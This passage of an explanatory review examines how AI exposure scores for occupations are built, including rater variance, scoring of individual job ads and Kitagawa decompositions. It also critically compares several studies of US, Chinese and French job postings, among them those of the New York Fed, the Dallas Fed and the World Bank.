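Mouchel and colleagues say that no data can settle the weight on latent exposure, but Henseke and colleagues tried to estimate it. They compared how strongly direct and latent exposure each predict workers' reported use of AI. In their benchmark model, latent exposure counted about a third as much as direct exposure, which would suggest a weight of 0.33 instead of 0.5. But the estimates were unstable because jobs with a lot of direct exposure also tend to have a lot of latent exposure. One model gave a weight slightly below zero and another gave about 2. Even a precise estimate would only show which weight best matched AI use in Britain in 2023 and 2024, so someone planning retraining for the 2030s could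 reasonably choose a higher one.

With the estimated weights in place of 0.5, the scores predicted which workers use AI almost as accurately as before. The usual 0.5 may therefore be fairly safe for studies that compare more and less exposed jobs, but it isn't safe for studies that count exposed workers.

### Ranks, panels and outside evidence

The most common remedy for unstable levels is to use ranks. Henseke and colleagues replace each job's score with its percentile, so a model that rates everything 0.1 higher gives the same result. But a percentile cannot show whether exposure is high or low in absolute terms, or whether it has risen for every job at once. Rankings also differ between models. If scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.81 means about three in ten of the cells in one model's top quarter fall outside the other's. The ranking of occupations can also change sharply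 with the definition of exposure. The rank correlation between the 2023 scores and the Claude-fitted version of the new index is 0.92 with the usual weight on latent exposure, but 0.54 when only direct exposure counts.

Using several raters deals with some of this. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) takes the average of eight models, since they do not fully agree on levels. An average gives a more stable score but hides the disagreement. Henseke and colleagues instead repeat every analysis nine times and report the whole range, along with a pooled estimate whose uncertainty includes the spread between raters:

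total variance = average variance within raters + (1 + 1/9) × variance between raters

If each of the nine estimates has a standard error of 0.02 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.06, the total variance is 0.0004 + 1.11 × 0.0036 = 0.0044. The pooled standard error is then about 0.066. A researcher who used a single model would have reported a standard error of 0.02, which is far too small.

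How much the choice of rater matters depends on the question. Henseke and colleagues found that pay in more exposed British occupations fell relative to other pay after 2022, although this decline had started before ChatGPT. All nine models gave nearly the same estimate. But in one of their analyses of British job postings, the estimate was positive with some models and negative with others. Researchers can't tell in advance which case they have, so they have good reason to use more than one rater. The range of estimates still covers only the models chosen, and it doesn't account for any bias they share.

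Outside evidence could in principle reduce shared bias. The new ratings from Mouchel and colleagues correctly identify which of two feasible tasks has recorded Claude use 64 to 67 percent of the time, up from 54 percent for the 2023 scores. But the improvement comes from the panel of models, not from the evidence. Adding the passages, working conditions and step-by-step instructions lowered average exposure from 0.465 to 0.311 without making the ranking of tasks more accurate. Because the researchers added all three together, they cannot tell which one lowered the scores. The news articles also cover offices much better than building sites, so a low score for manual work may only reflect a lack of coverage.

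Fitting the index to recorded Claude use favours whichever model gives the lowest ratings, because Claude's records show no use for about 92 percent of tasks. Qwen3 received 51 percent of the weight, and two of the seven models received none. As a result, average exposure for the lowest-paid fifth of workers fell from 0.127 to 0.086. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the unfitted version for describing what AI can do, and the fitted one only for matching adoption on one platform.

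A representative survey avoids the bias towards one company's users. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a national sample of American workers how they use generative AI and linked the answers to detailed occupations and tasks. Exposure scores explained some of the differences in adoption, but far from all. In most occupations and tasks where anyone used AI, fewer than half of workers did. A survey like this is probably the best available check on whether a score describes current work, but it can't show what AI could do for people who haven't tried it.

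### How quickly a rating ages

All these remedies produce scores for a single point in time, so an occupation's 2023 score stays the same as AI changes. Lund and colleagues describe the 2023 scores as measuring what was technically feasible for a language model in early 2023. AI agents have since improved on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often they complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

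The index measures finished projects, not time saved, so the increase can't be converted into new exposure scores. But it shows how much can change during the period a single hiring study covers. A regression with fixed scores treats a designer as equally exposed in 2023 and in late 2026. This matters little if every occupation's exposure has grown in proportion, because the ranking stays the same, but it matters more if exposure has grown much faster in some kinds of work than in others.

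Rating the tasks again on a schedule could keep exposure scores current. Mouchel and colleagues built their index as a program that publishes dated releases and keeps the old ones for comparison. Their rubric specifies a 2026 system, so readers know which technology the scores refer to. But a new release may combine new models, new evidence and a new rubric. Yin and colleagues warn that rerunning the old rubric with a new model introduces a systematic bias relative to the original scores. To separate progress in AI from a change of rater, researchers would need both the old and the new model to rate the same tasks under both rubrics.

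Newer models don't always give higher scores. In the British study, average exposure fell from 0.40 with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.29 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the later model is far more capable. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 0.35 to 0.46 and then returned to 0.35. One likely reason is that the prompt covers what language models can do without naming a system, so the scores depend on which technology each model assumes. Newer models may also have been trained on text about how people use AI. Henseke and colleagues tested whether ratings drifted towards activities already common in Claude conversations, and found clear drift in one of six comparisons between model generations.

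Scores for separate stages of capability make the imagined technology explicit. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet what percentage of each O\*NET task AI could do at five stages:

1. machine learning before ChatGPT
2. early language models
3. models that also handle images and video
4. models that reason step by step
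5. agents that carry out whole workflows with little supervision

Customer service representatives score about 50 percent at the second stage and more than 80 percent by the fourth. Because each occupation has several scores, researchers can test whether employment fell most in the occupations whose exposure rose most. Dominski and Lee compared American survey data from the winter of 2022–23 with data from two years later. Occupations with larger increases in exposure tended to have lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter working hours.

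Rating tasks in five stages is a better match for a technology that keeps changing, but the ratings are estimates, not results from testing five systems. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to reconstruct what older tools could do and predict what reasoning models and agents would be able to do, though neither was a reasoning model. The two gave similar scores, which is reassuring only if they don't share the same mistaken expectations. The stages also track what was possible, while firms adopt new systems at different speeds. A customer service centre that still used a 2023 chatbot in 2025 would be given the fourth-stage score even though its software belonged to the second stage.

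## Scoring each posting instead of each occupation

Rating O\*NET's tasks again with a newer model updates the ratings but not the task list. If employers stop asking paralegals to draft routine letters and ask them to meet clients instead, the job ads change within months, but the occupation keeps its old exposure score. A researcher using fixed scores therefore can't detect such changes within an occupation, however many postings the data contain.

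Jobs change even when their titles stay the same. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026) compared O\*NET's task lists from 2018 and 2022 for occupations that kept the same title and code, and found at least some change in 46 percent of them. Meisenbacher and colleagues matched American job ads to O\*NET tasks and found that ads for computer and information research scientists increasingly describe work on machine-learning algorithms and data mining.

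Ads with the same job title can also differ a lot at any one time. In the Chinese data used in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, ads for production workers have an average exposure of about 0.17 in the lowest wage band and 0.48 in a high one, where the work is mostly keeping quality records and coordinating rather than assembling. Ads for Java developers list nearly the same tasks at every level of experience, so a single score describes them much better.

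Wang and colleagues avoid the fixed task list by giving every ad a score of its own, from the tasks in its text.

### From an ad to a score

Lightcast's American data contain more than 188 million postings from January 2021 to June 2025, too many to run through a language model. Wang and colleagues grouped each half-year's postings by occupation, seniority and industry, which produced 25,349 groups in total. They then dropped groups with fewer than 20 postings in a half-year and randomly sampled 5 percent of the remaining postings, which gave them 9,373,092.

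Two small language models then processed each ad. The first, Llama-3.1-8B, used the title, the text and Lightcast's list of skills to pick out three to ten tasks, with instructions to describe the particular job and not the typical one. It also matched each task to a specialised skill, such as a programming language, or a common one, such as communication. Tasks matched to specialised skills count double, much as core tasks do in the 2023 scores. The second model, GPT-5-nano, rated each task E0, E1 or E2, using the 2023 threshold. The ad's score is the usual beta, calculated from its own tasks.

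One published example is an ad for a senior technical consultant with eight tasks, seven specialised and one common, so the weights add up to 15. Two of the specialised tasks are E2, including one to build AI agents that search a company's documents. The other six tasks are E1, so the ad scores 11/15 + 0.5 × 4/15 = 0.87. In an ad for a junior retail sales associate, only monitoring the stock has any exposure (E2), and the published score is 0.07. That score appears to weight all seven tasks equally. Using the weights printed beside the tasks, it would be 0.09.

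GPT-5-nano's instructions don't include the date of the ad, so it applies the same standard to ads from 2021 and 2025. This makes the scores comparable over time. Wang and colleagues call their measure "dynamic", but mean exposure can change only because employers write different ads, not because AI improves.

The new scores, averaged by occupation, correlate highly with the 2023 scores. Mean exposure is 0.396 overall, 0.582 for senior ads, 0.426 for junior ads and 0.381 for intermediate ads. Lightcast labels an ad junior or senior only if its wording is clear. All other ads count as intermediate, and they make up 87 percent of the sample.

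### Splitting a change into three parts

Once every ad has its own score, a cell's average score can change as well as its share of postings. Wang and colleagues separate the two with a method that Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 for comparing rates between populations. The change in mean exposure is the sum of three parts:

- **Shifted hiring** = sum over cells of (change in share × old score)
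- **Rewritten jobs** = sum over cells of (old share × change in score)
- **Interaction** = sum over cells of (change in share × change in score)

An invented labour market with two cells is enough to see how it works.

| Cell | Share before | Share after | Score before | Score after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Mean exposure starts at 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40 and ends at 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32, a change of −0.08. The three parts are:

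- shifted hiring: (−0.1 × 0.6) + (0.1 × 0.2) = −0.04
- rewritten jobs: (0.5 × −0.1) + (0.5 × 0) = −0.05
- interaction: (−0.1 × −0.1) + (0.1 × 0) = +0.01

A researcher with fixed scores would find only the −0.04 and miss half of the fall.

The interaction is positive here, even though both changes in cell A lower exposure, because it corrects an overcount in the second part. That part counts the rewriting in cell A as if the cell still had half of all ads. The cell now has only 40 percent, so the rewriting lowers the mean by 0.04 instead of 0.05, and the interaction adds back the 0.01 difference. An older version of the method splits the interaction equally between the other two parts, which would give −0.035 for shifted hiring and −0.045 for rewritten jobs. Wang and colleagues report both versions and reach similar conclusions.

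### What happened to American postings

Wang and colleagues compare every quarter with the average for 2021, which was about 0.398.

| Quarter | Change in mean exposure since 2021 |
| --- | --- |
| 2022, first | +0.017 |
| 2022, third | +0.007 |
| 2023, second | −0.002 |
| 2023, third | −0.018 |
| 2024, third | −0.006 |
| 2025, second | −0.020 |

Mean exposure rose to a peak of 0.415 in early 2022, fell through 2023 and partly recovered, then dropped to its lowest level in the final quarter of the sample. These movements are small, and the fall from the peak to that final quarter was about 9 percent.

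The timing of the fall doesn't fit ChatGPT's release very well. More than a quarter of the fall between early 2022 and the third quarter of 2023 came before the end of September 2022, when ChatGPT didn't yet exist. Nearly half came in the third quarter of 2023 alone. Wang and colleagues note that business versions of these tools arrived around then and cite ChatGPT Enterprise, though they don't claim that it caused the drop. OpenAI launched that product at the end of August, so it can't have affected ads posted in July. The drop was sudden and half reversed within two quarters, so it could also come from a change in which ads Lightcast collected, but the published results don't settle this.

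Before the third quarter of 2023, shifted hiring mostly raised mean exposure, and rewriting had very little effect. From that quarter on, both lowered it, and rewriting became more important. Wang and colleagues attribute 52 percent of the decline between then and June 2025 to shifted hiring, 39.5 percent to rewritten jobs and 8.5 percent to the interaction between the two.

Their paper describes these percentages as shares of the decline, which isn't quite right. They are shares of the total obtained by adding the sizes of the three parts and ignoring their signs. In the example with two cells, this gives 40 percent for shifted hiring, 50 percent for rewriting and 10 percent for the interaction. As shares of the actual fall of 0.08, they would be 50, 62.5 and −12.5 percent. The published split is a fair guide to which part was larger, but it doesn't mean that 39.5 percent of the fall would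 have been avoided if employers hadn't rewritten their job descriptions.

### Senior and junior postings

Wang and colleagues also ran the decomposition separately for each seniority level. The table uses the same kind of percentages, again from the third quarter of 2023.

| Postings | Shifted hiring | Rewritten jobs | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 52.0% | 39.5% | 8.5% |
| Junior | 60.2% | 18.2% | 21.6% |
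| Intermediate | 47.7% | 45.0% | 7.3% |
| Senior | 70.8% | 24.0% | 5.2% |

They interpret the results to mean that senior jobs adjusted earlier and mainly through shifted hiring, while junior jobs adjusted through a broader mix. The data support the claim about senior jobs, where hiring began to shift away from exposed work in the second quarter of 2022. But employers can't have been adjusting to a product that hadn't been released yet, which is a reason to look for another cause, at least for the first phase of the shift.

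The "broader mix" for junior jobs depends almost entirely on the interaction. Rewriting alone accounts for a smaller share among junior ads than among senior ones, so the table doesn't support the idea that employers have been rewriting entry-level jobs in particular. The junior interaction comes mostly from cells where the number of ads grew relative to others while their exposure fell, and from cells where the reverse happened. Employers may have been expanding the junior roles that they had made less exposed. Junior cells are also small, with about 655,000 ads spread over 18 quarters and thousands of cells, so chance affects them more.

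The sample ends in June 2025, before most of the growth in AI agent use. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) covers the period after that with 34.8 million Lightcast postings from listed American companies. It measures exposure by firm instead of by ad. A firm counts as more exposed if its shares tend to do better in weeks when agent use grows quickly on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to more than 400 models.

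After Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, its programming agent, in September 2025, postings grew 4.7 percent less over six months at firms one standard deviation higher on this measure. The effect was in non-senior postings, and Borri and colleagues found no statistically significant change in senior ones. This is consistent with the earlier results, since a firm can post fewer junior jobs without changing the average exposure of the jobs it posts. Share prices measure a firm's exposure only indirectly, though firms with high scores were later somewhat more likely to mention AI agents in their official filings. The standard occupational scores, including the 2023 ones, added little to the prediction.

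### Which characteristics explain the shift

The Kitagawa method shows how much of a change comes from the mix of cells, but a cell combines occupation, industry and seniority. To find out which of these matters most, Wang and colleagues use a second method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which economists first applied to wage gaps. It compares the averages before and after ChatGPT and splits the difference into an explained part and an unexplained part:

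explained part = sum over characteristics of (change in the characteristic's share × its link with exposure before ChatGPT)

Internships, for example, grew from 10.2 to 11.9 percent of junior ads. Before ChatGPT, their exposure averaged 0.581, compared with 0.419 for other junior ads. Given that gap, the growth in internships would have raised the average exposure of junior ads by 0.017 × 0.162, or about 0.003. The actual method's figure will differ because it uses a regression, which estimates each characteristic's link with exposure while holding the others constant.

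Mean exposure fell by 0.015, from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 after it. Changes in the listed characteristics explain 0.010 of that fall, and occupation alone accounts for about 90 percent of the explained part, far more than industry, remote work or the rest. Studies with fixed occupational scores miss the rewriting, but they should pick up most of the shift in hiring, because most of that shift was between occupations.

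The unexplained third is not a second estimate of how much employers rewrote jobs, and Wang and colleagues don't interpret it as one. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that the two methods share an aim but overlap only in special circumstances. The explained part would closely match shifted hiring if the regression had a separate term for every cell. Wang and colleagues instead use separate terms for each occupation, each industry and so on, and the unexplained part then also includes anything the regression leaves out.

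### Other reasons a score can fall

The three parts of the Kitagawa decomposition add up to the total change whatever caused it, so interest rates, a property slump and AI could all produce the same numbers. Wang and colleagues partly address this by running the decomposition within each industry and holding industry sizes fixed, so that a slump in finance as a whole can't affect the result. Shifted hiring then has a somewhat smaller effect but still lowers exposure from the third quarter of 2023, and the effect of rewriting hardly changes. The check doesn't cover slumps that hit some jobs in an industry harder than others. If banks respond to higher rates by hiring fewer analysts but keep replacing tellers, the mix of jobs in finance shifts even without AI.

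The name "rewritten jobs" is also somewhat misleading for the second part, which measures changes in a cell's average score. That average can change without any employer changing a word. Among the Chinese production workers, the low-paid jobs score about 0.17 and some of the high-paid ones about 0.48. If the high-paid jobs fall from 20 to 10 percent of the ads in a cell, its average drops from 0.232 to 0.201, and the decomposition counts this as rewriting. To rule this out, a researcher would have to follow the same employer's ads for the same job over time.

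An ad's text may change even when the job does not, because companies write ads from templates and the templates change. Suppose an ad lists four equally weighted tasks, two of them E1, and scores 0.5. The company then adds a standard line about keeping the workplace safe, which the model extracts as a fifth, unexposed task, and the score falls to 0.4. If one ad in ten gained such a line, mean exposure would fall by 0.01, roughly the size of the total change in exposure that Wang and colleagues found from rewriting.

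Language models have changed how employers write ads. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated that by October 2023 such models had helped to write 3 to 4 percent of all LinkedIn postings and 5 to 10 percent of those from small firms. Most of the increase came in the first half of 2023, close to when the exposure scores began to fall, so it could account for part of the fall. It probably can't explain much of it by itself. If 4 percent of ads had lowered the mean score by about 0.007 in late 2023, those ads would have had to score about 0.18 lower on average than before. But the LinkedIn estimate stops in October 2023, and the share may have grown since.

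In an online experiment that MIT Sloan summarises, about three-quarters of employers accepted an AI-written draft, and most of them posted it unedited. Those ads were 15 percent less likely to lead to a hire, apparently because easy drafting attracted employers with little interest in hiring. The tasks listed in such an ad may reflect how the model describes the job more than how the employer would. It is hard to guess whether that raises or lowers exposure scores.

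The raters are language models too. Wang and colleagues report no human check of the extracted tasks or the labels, and the high correlation with the 2023 scores mostly shows that the method can tell office work from manual work. Some labels are debatable. In the consultant's ad, GPT-5-nano rated a task that involves building links to a company's business data as E1, though its instructions exclude from that class any task that needs internal data. If the model overrates exposure by the same amount every quarter, the error cancels out when quarters are compared. But if its ratings depend on wording, the score may fall when employers start to describe the same phone call as "building relationships" instead of "answering queries", even though the work hasn't changed.

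### How much rewriting to expect

Some change in the content of jobs is normal. Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020), in *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, applied the same three-part split to O\*NET's surveys of workers in 371 occupations between 2005 and 2015. Changes within occupations outweighed shifts between them for all 17 job attributes they focused on, and for 222 of the 244 survey questions. For example, the share of workers who rated teamwork as highly important rose by 5.6 percentage points, of which changes within occupations contributed 5.3 points, shifts between occupations 0.7, and the interaction −0.4.

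Wang and colleagues found the opposite, with shifts in hiring accounting for more of the change than rewritten jobs. The most likely reason is that Freeman and colleagues studied all employed people, whose mix of occupations changes slowly, while the mix of new job ads can change sharply from one quarter to the next. If jobs changed as much as Freeman and colleagues found in a decade before generative AI, employers would have rewritten some of them between 2021 and 2025 anyway.

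In a simulation in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, a language model redesigned 10,000 public-sector roles around AI. It changed at least one task in 96 percent of the roles but replaced only 12 percent of the original tasks. Mean exposure fell only from 0.456 to 0.447, because one kind of new work raised it and another lowered it. Wang and colleagues attribute a fall of about the same size to rewriting, but American employers seem unlikely to have redesigned nearly every job by the middle of 2025. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different raters and different jobs, but it is another reason to suspect that something besides AI was changing the ads.

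The best comparison with real ads comes from China, where the rewriting goes in the opposite direction. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* scores a fixed catalogue of tasks and requirements once and then searches for them in 752.6 million ads, so the same phrase always gets the same score. On the three job platforms with stable coverage, mean exposure fell by 0.012 between late 2023 and April 2026. With each occupation's weight held at its starting level, it rose by 0.012. The shift in hiring between occupations therefore lowered exposure by 0.024, and changes within occupations offset half of that. Holding industries fixed as well gave almost the same result.

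*The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* also tests whether employers drop the most exposed tasks from the jobs they continue to advertise. Occupations with exposure scores 0.1 higher lost about 12 percent more of their share of postings. For broad types of task, the same difference in exposure meant a loss of about 8 percent, nearly all of it because the occupations that contain those tasks shrank. Within the occupations that remained, exposed tasks were no more likely to disappear than others. The paper adds that an ordinary business cycle could explain the pattern as well as AI could.

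China's labour market differs from America's, and the Chinese series starts only after the sharp American drop of 2023. In both studies, employers' ads have moved towards less exposed occupations. The studies differ on the direction of the rewriting, which is a good reason not to rely on the 39.5 percent figure until someone has followed the same employers' ads over time and had people check the labels.

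## Two Federal Reserve studies of US job postings

Most researchers who track hiring still give every posting the score of its occupation. Economists at two regional Federal Reserve banks did this in 2026, using Lightcast postings and scores from Anthropic's records of Claude use. In May, Liberty Street Economics reported little indication that AI had lowered demand for exposed work. In September, Dodini and Smith of the Dallas Fed reported "strong evidence" that it had. Both teams found that postings for exposed occupations had fallen relative to other postings, but they disagree about when AI could have started to affect postings and whether the gap kept growing.

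### The New York Fed's comparison

Audoly, Guerin and Topa run a standard event study covering 2018 to 2025. They compare occupations that score at least 0.2 with all others and measure the gap from the third quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. They don't mention a control for industry.

The gap began to open before 2022, showed no clear additional break after ChatGPT's release, and stopped growing after 2023. The early start is a serious problem for the view that AI caused the gap. The levelling off is weaker evidence against that view, because the gap could stay flat if exposed occupations were recovering from an earlier slump while AI reduced demand for them.

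Occupations that score 0.4 or more account for less than 10 percent of workers and vacancies, while 40 percent of workers are in occupations that score zero. A cutoff of 0.2 puts occupations that score 0.10 or 0.19 in the comparison group with those that score zero, so the measured gap may be too small. But Liberty Street Economics reports similar results with other cutoffs, and a badly placed cutoff would probably distort the size of the gap more than its timing.

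The weights can matter as much as the cutoff. Suppose the exposed group contains only programmers, with 100 postings in 2019, and customer service representatives, with 900. Programmer postings then halve, and the others don't change. The average fall is 25 percent with equal weights, but 5 percent with weights from 2019 vacancies, which the New York Fed used. (The regression works with logs, which changes these figures slightly.) Both figures are correct, but the first describes the typical exposed occupation and the second the typical exposed vacancy. A collapse in postings for a small occupation therefore hardly shows in the New York Fed's chart.

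### The Dallas Fed's comparison

Dodini and Smith compare occupations within the same industry in Texas, such as accountants and nurses at hospitals. They measure how postings differ with each additional 10 percentage points of automatable tasks, rather than using a cutoff. Each additional 10 points was associated with 5 percent fewer postings by the end of 2023 and about 8 percent fewer by the first quarter of 2025. By then, postings for an occupation that scores 15 percent would have fallen about 8 percent relative to those for one in the same industry that scores 5 percent.

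A slope uses more of the information in the scores than a cutoff does, but a few occupations with extreme scores can determine it. Suppose three equally weighted occupations score 0, 5 and 30 percent. Postings fall by 21 percent for the third and don't change for the other two. The straight line that best fits these points gives a fall of about 7.5 percent per 10 points. It implies that postings for the middle occupation fell by nearly 4 percent relative to the first, though neither changed. Dodini and Smith's most exposed occupations are mostly in software, web design and other computer-heavy work. Their slope may therefore largely reflect a slump in software jobs, including those at banks and hospitals, and provide little evidence about clerks.

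They also followed individual firms that had postings throughout the period, and measured how exposed each firm's advertised jobs were before ChatGPT. More exposed firms had cut their postings by 5 to 6 percent by the middle of 2024 and by 8 to 9 percent by early 2026. Firm closures and new firms that need fewer people therefore can't account for the whole fall. The method leaves out any firm that stopped advertising altogether, which would be the most drastic response to AI.

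Exposed firms also changed which jobs they advertised. Firms whose earlier ads were 10 percent more automatable later posted jobs whose share of automatable tasks was 2 percentage points lower. Dodini and Smith read this as a move away from work that AI can do, but part of the change could be chance. A company that normally advertises for equal numbers of developers and drivers might happen to post three developer ads and one driver ad before ChatGPT's release. It would then look highly exposed, and its return to its normal mix would look like a move away from exposed work. Chance matters less for large firms with hundreds of ads, but Dodini and Smith don't say how much weight those firms get.

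### Two different Anthropic scores

The New York Fed's description matches Anthropic's observed exposure from March 2026, with the same three conditions (feasible, seen in use, automated more than assisted) and the same weighting by working time. However, Anthropic found zero exposure for 30 percent of workers, while the New York Fed found it for 40 percent. The two teams may have used different employment data or matched occupation codes differently. The difference shouldn't affect the main result much, because workers with zero exposure are in the comparison group anyway.

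The Dallas Fed's score is harder to identify. Dodini and Smith describe a metric "developed by Anthropic" that links O\*NET tasks to Claude use, and give medical records technicians a score of nearly 5 percent. Euronews' *How AI will reshape work* (2026) lists medical record specialists, almost certainly the same job, at 66.7 percent on observed exposure, among the highest of any occupation.

A simple change of scale can't explain this. If the Dallas scores were the observed exposure figures divided by about 13, computer programmers, who lead Anthropic's ranking at 74.5 percent, would score less than 6 percent, so no two occupations could differ by the 10 points that Dodini and Smith use as their unit. Unless the 5 percent is an error, the Dallas score must also rank occupations differently, with software work scoring much further above records work. It may use an earlier release of Anthropic's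 usage data, but the article doesn't name a version.

Dodini and Smith call the 2-point change in firms' ads a reduction of nearly 50 percent relative to the mean, so the mean must be a little over 4 percent, which is less than half of 10 points. Applying "8 percent per 10 points" to the New York Fed's scores, where the exposed group starts at 20 points, would greatly overstate the effect.

### What could explain the different readings

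| | New York Fed | Dallas Fed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Area | United States | Texas, with a national check |
| Unit | Occupation, by quarter | Occupation within industry, by quarter; also firms |
| Score | Matches observed exposure | Anthropic usage score, version not named |
| Exposure enters as | A cutoff of 0.2 | A slope per 10 points |
| Industry control | None mentioned | Yes |
| Weights | Vacancies in 2019 | Not stated |
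| Gap set to zero | Third quarter of 2022 | Before ChatGPT, quarter not stated |

Texas is an unlikely explanation, since Dodini and Smith got similar results when they ran the same model on the whole country. The industry control is a better candidate. Imagine two industries with 100 postings each. In technology, 80 postings are for exposed occupations and 20 for others, and in health care it is the other way round. Then technology firms halve all their postings, whatever the occupation, and health care doesn't change:

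- exposed postings fall from 80 + 20 = 100 to 40 + 20 = 60
- other postings fall from 20 + 80 = 100 to 10 + 80 = 90

Without an industry control, exposed postings end up a third lower relative to the rest (60/90 = 0.67), but within each industry the gap is zero. If a boom and slump in technology opened the New York Fed's gap before 2022, a comparison within industries would remove that effect and leave only the differences between occupations in the same industry, so both banks' estimates could be correct.

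Industry controls can also hide some of AI's effect on hiring. If AI takes customers away from translation agencies, the agencies will advertise for fewer translators and fewer receptionists. If postings for both fall at the same rate, a comparison within the industry will find no gap between them, even though AI caused the whole decline.

The reference period could also contribute. Suppose exposed postings, relative to others, were 6 percent above their late-2022 level in mid-2021 and 5 percent below it at the end of 2023. The fall is 5 percent if measured from late 2022, but about 8 percent if measured from the average of mid-2021 and late 2022, which is 3 percent above the late-2022 level. A researcher who extended the earlier decline in a straight line would have expected a fall of about 6 percent by the end of 2023 and would conclude that nothing new had happened.

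This makes the period before ChatGPT's release the most important part of the Dallas Fed's results, but Dodini and Smith's text covers only the quarters after it. They report no test for a pre-trend, so their article can't establish that the gap was flat before the release. The New York Fed hasn't published a within-industry version of its comparison. Running each bank's regression with the other's score and controls would probably settle most of these questions, but neither bank has published such a test.

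A study with a similar design gives the Dallas result some support. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, used 368 million Lightcast postings from 2016 to 2025 and an exposure score that draws on recorded use of language models. They compared the most exposed quarter of occupations with the rest in the same metropolitan area, industry and month. After ChatGPT's release, postings for the exposed quarter fell by 9 log points, or about 8.6 percent, relative to the others. So a national fall can remain even when occupations are compared within the same industry. Cerina and colleagues call the effect causal. They found it mainly with scores based on measured use of AI, and much less with scores based on what AI is capable of. That is consistent with AI reducing demand, but the same pattern would appear if firms first cut staff and then turned to AI to cover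 the work.

### The World Bank's substitution score

Both banks used a single score for each occupation. *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, a World Bank working paper by Liu, Wang and Yu (2025), uses two. The exposure score estimates how far generative AI applies to an occupation, and the substitution score estimates how likely employers are to replace its workers with AI. Liu, Wang and Yu compared occupations above and below the median substitution score that had similar exposure. For example, a lawyer and a typist might both do work that suits a language model, but an employer could probably replace the typist more easily.

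*Reproducibility package for Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) lists the ILO's exposure scores and the complementarity data from Pizzinelli and colleagues among its inputs. Neither score comes from Claude's records, so any agreement with the Dallas Fed's results can't be due to a shared quirk in Anthropic's data, though the postings again come from Lightcast.

In a sample of 285 million postings from 2018 to mid-2025, postings for the more replaceable occupations fell by an average of 12 percent relative to the others. The gap was 6 percent in the first year after ChatGPT's release and 18 percent by the third. Liu and colleagues report no significant difference in trends between the two groups before the release. The New York Fed found almost the opposite pattern, with the gap opening early and then levelling off.

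The different score may be the main reason. The New York Fed's score gives assisted use half weight, so its exposed group includes occupations in which Claude mostly helps people. Rising demand for those occupations could offset falling demand for others in the group. The World Bank design is meant to remove this mixture. But the complementarity data rely partly on working conditions, so the substitution score may also pick out jobs that people can do from home, which had a separate boom and slump.

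How Liu and colleagues handled small numbers could matter too. They split the postings into about 6.8 million cells, one for each combination of state, industry, occupation and quarter. A logarithm doesn't work for cells with no postings, so they used the inverse hyperbolic sine:

transformed count = ln(count + square root of (count² + 1))

This transformation behaves like a logarithm only for large counts. A cell that goes from one posting to none changes by 0.88, more than a cell that goes from 200 to 100, which changes by 0.69. Unless the regression gives large cells more weight, thousands of tiny cells can dominate the average, so 12 percent may not be a good estimate of the share of ads that disappeared. The direction of the result is probably more reliable than its size.

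### The November 2026 vacancy report

In November 2026, news sites reported that vacancies were falling in the occupations most at risk from AI, even for experienced workers. Gibson (2026), in *AI and employment*, attributes the figures to AI-LERT, an indicator from the credit insurer Coface and a French research group, the Observatory for Threatened and Emerging Jobs (OEM). Aurélien Duthoit of Coface and Axelle Arquié, a co-founder of the observatory, wrote the study. Its design is nearly the same as that of the Dallas Fed's study, but its main data are French, so it can't show which of the two American banks is right.

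The ads come from France Travail, the French public employment service. The study covers ads that employers posted there themselves from early 2021 to the third quarter of 2026, according to *Métiers exposés à l'IA* (2026), an article on Le Fil IA, a French news site written by AI agents. These ads made up 32.6 percent of the service's listings in early 2026.

In the third quarter of 2026, an occupation with 10 points more exposure than another in the same sector had 12.4 percent lower growth in vacancies since the third quarter of 2022. The figure was 10.8 percent for Germany and 10.2 percent for Sweden. Gibson reports shortfalls of 20 to 35 percent relative to sector trends in fields such as accounting, human resources, IT and law. Manual trades, health care, security and cleaning showed no significant decline.

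The 12.4 percent can't be compared with the Dallas Fed's 8 percent. An earlier paper from Coface describes a score built by breaking tasks into elementary actions and projecting their exposure through successive phases of the technology. It measures what AI could technically automate rather than what people use Claude for. AI-LERT seems likely to use this score. If it does, 10 points may separate quite ordinary occupations, whereas 10 points on the Dallas scale is more than twice the mean.

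Duthoit and Arquié found no significant relationship before ChatGPT, and a decline from the third quarter of 2023. This is helpful evidence, but their data include only six quarters before the reference quarter, all during the recovery from the pandemic, while the New York Fed had almost five years of earlier data. A modest pre-trend could easily fail to reach significance with only six quarters. Duthoit says the results don't isolate the contribution of AI.

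The study also estimates that the affected fields are missing more than 100,000 vacancies a year compared with the trend in their own sectors. Because of this comparison, the estimate also counts ads that employers only moved to other kinds of work.

### Junior and experienced roles

The studies also disagree about junior roles in highly exposed occupations, though neither found a change that began with ChatGPT's release. Liberty Street Economics found no trend in junior postings relative to senior ones. Cerina and colleagues found that junior postings fell considerably more than senior ones, but that this gap opened in 2021 and 2022.

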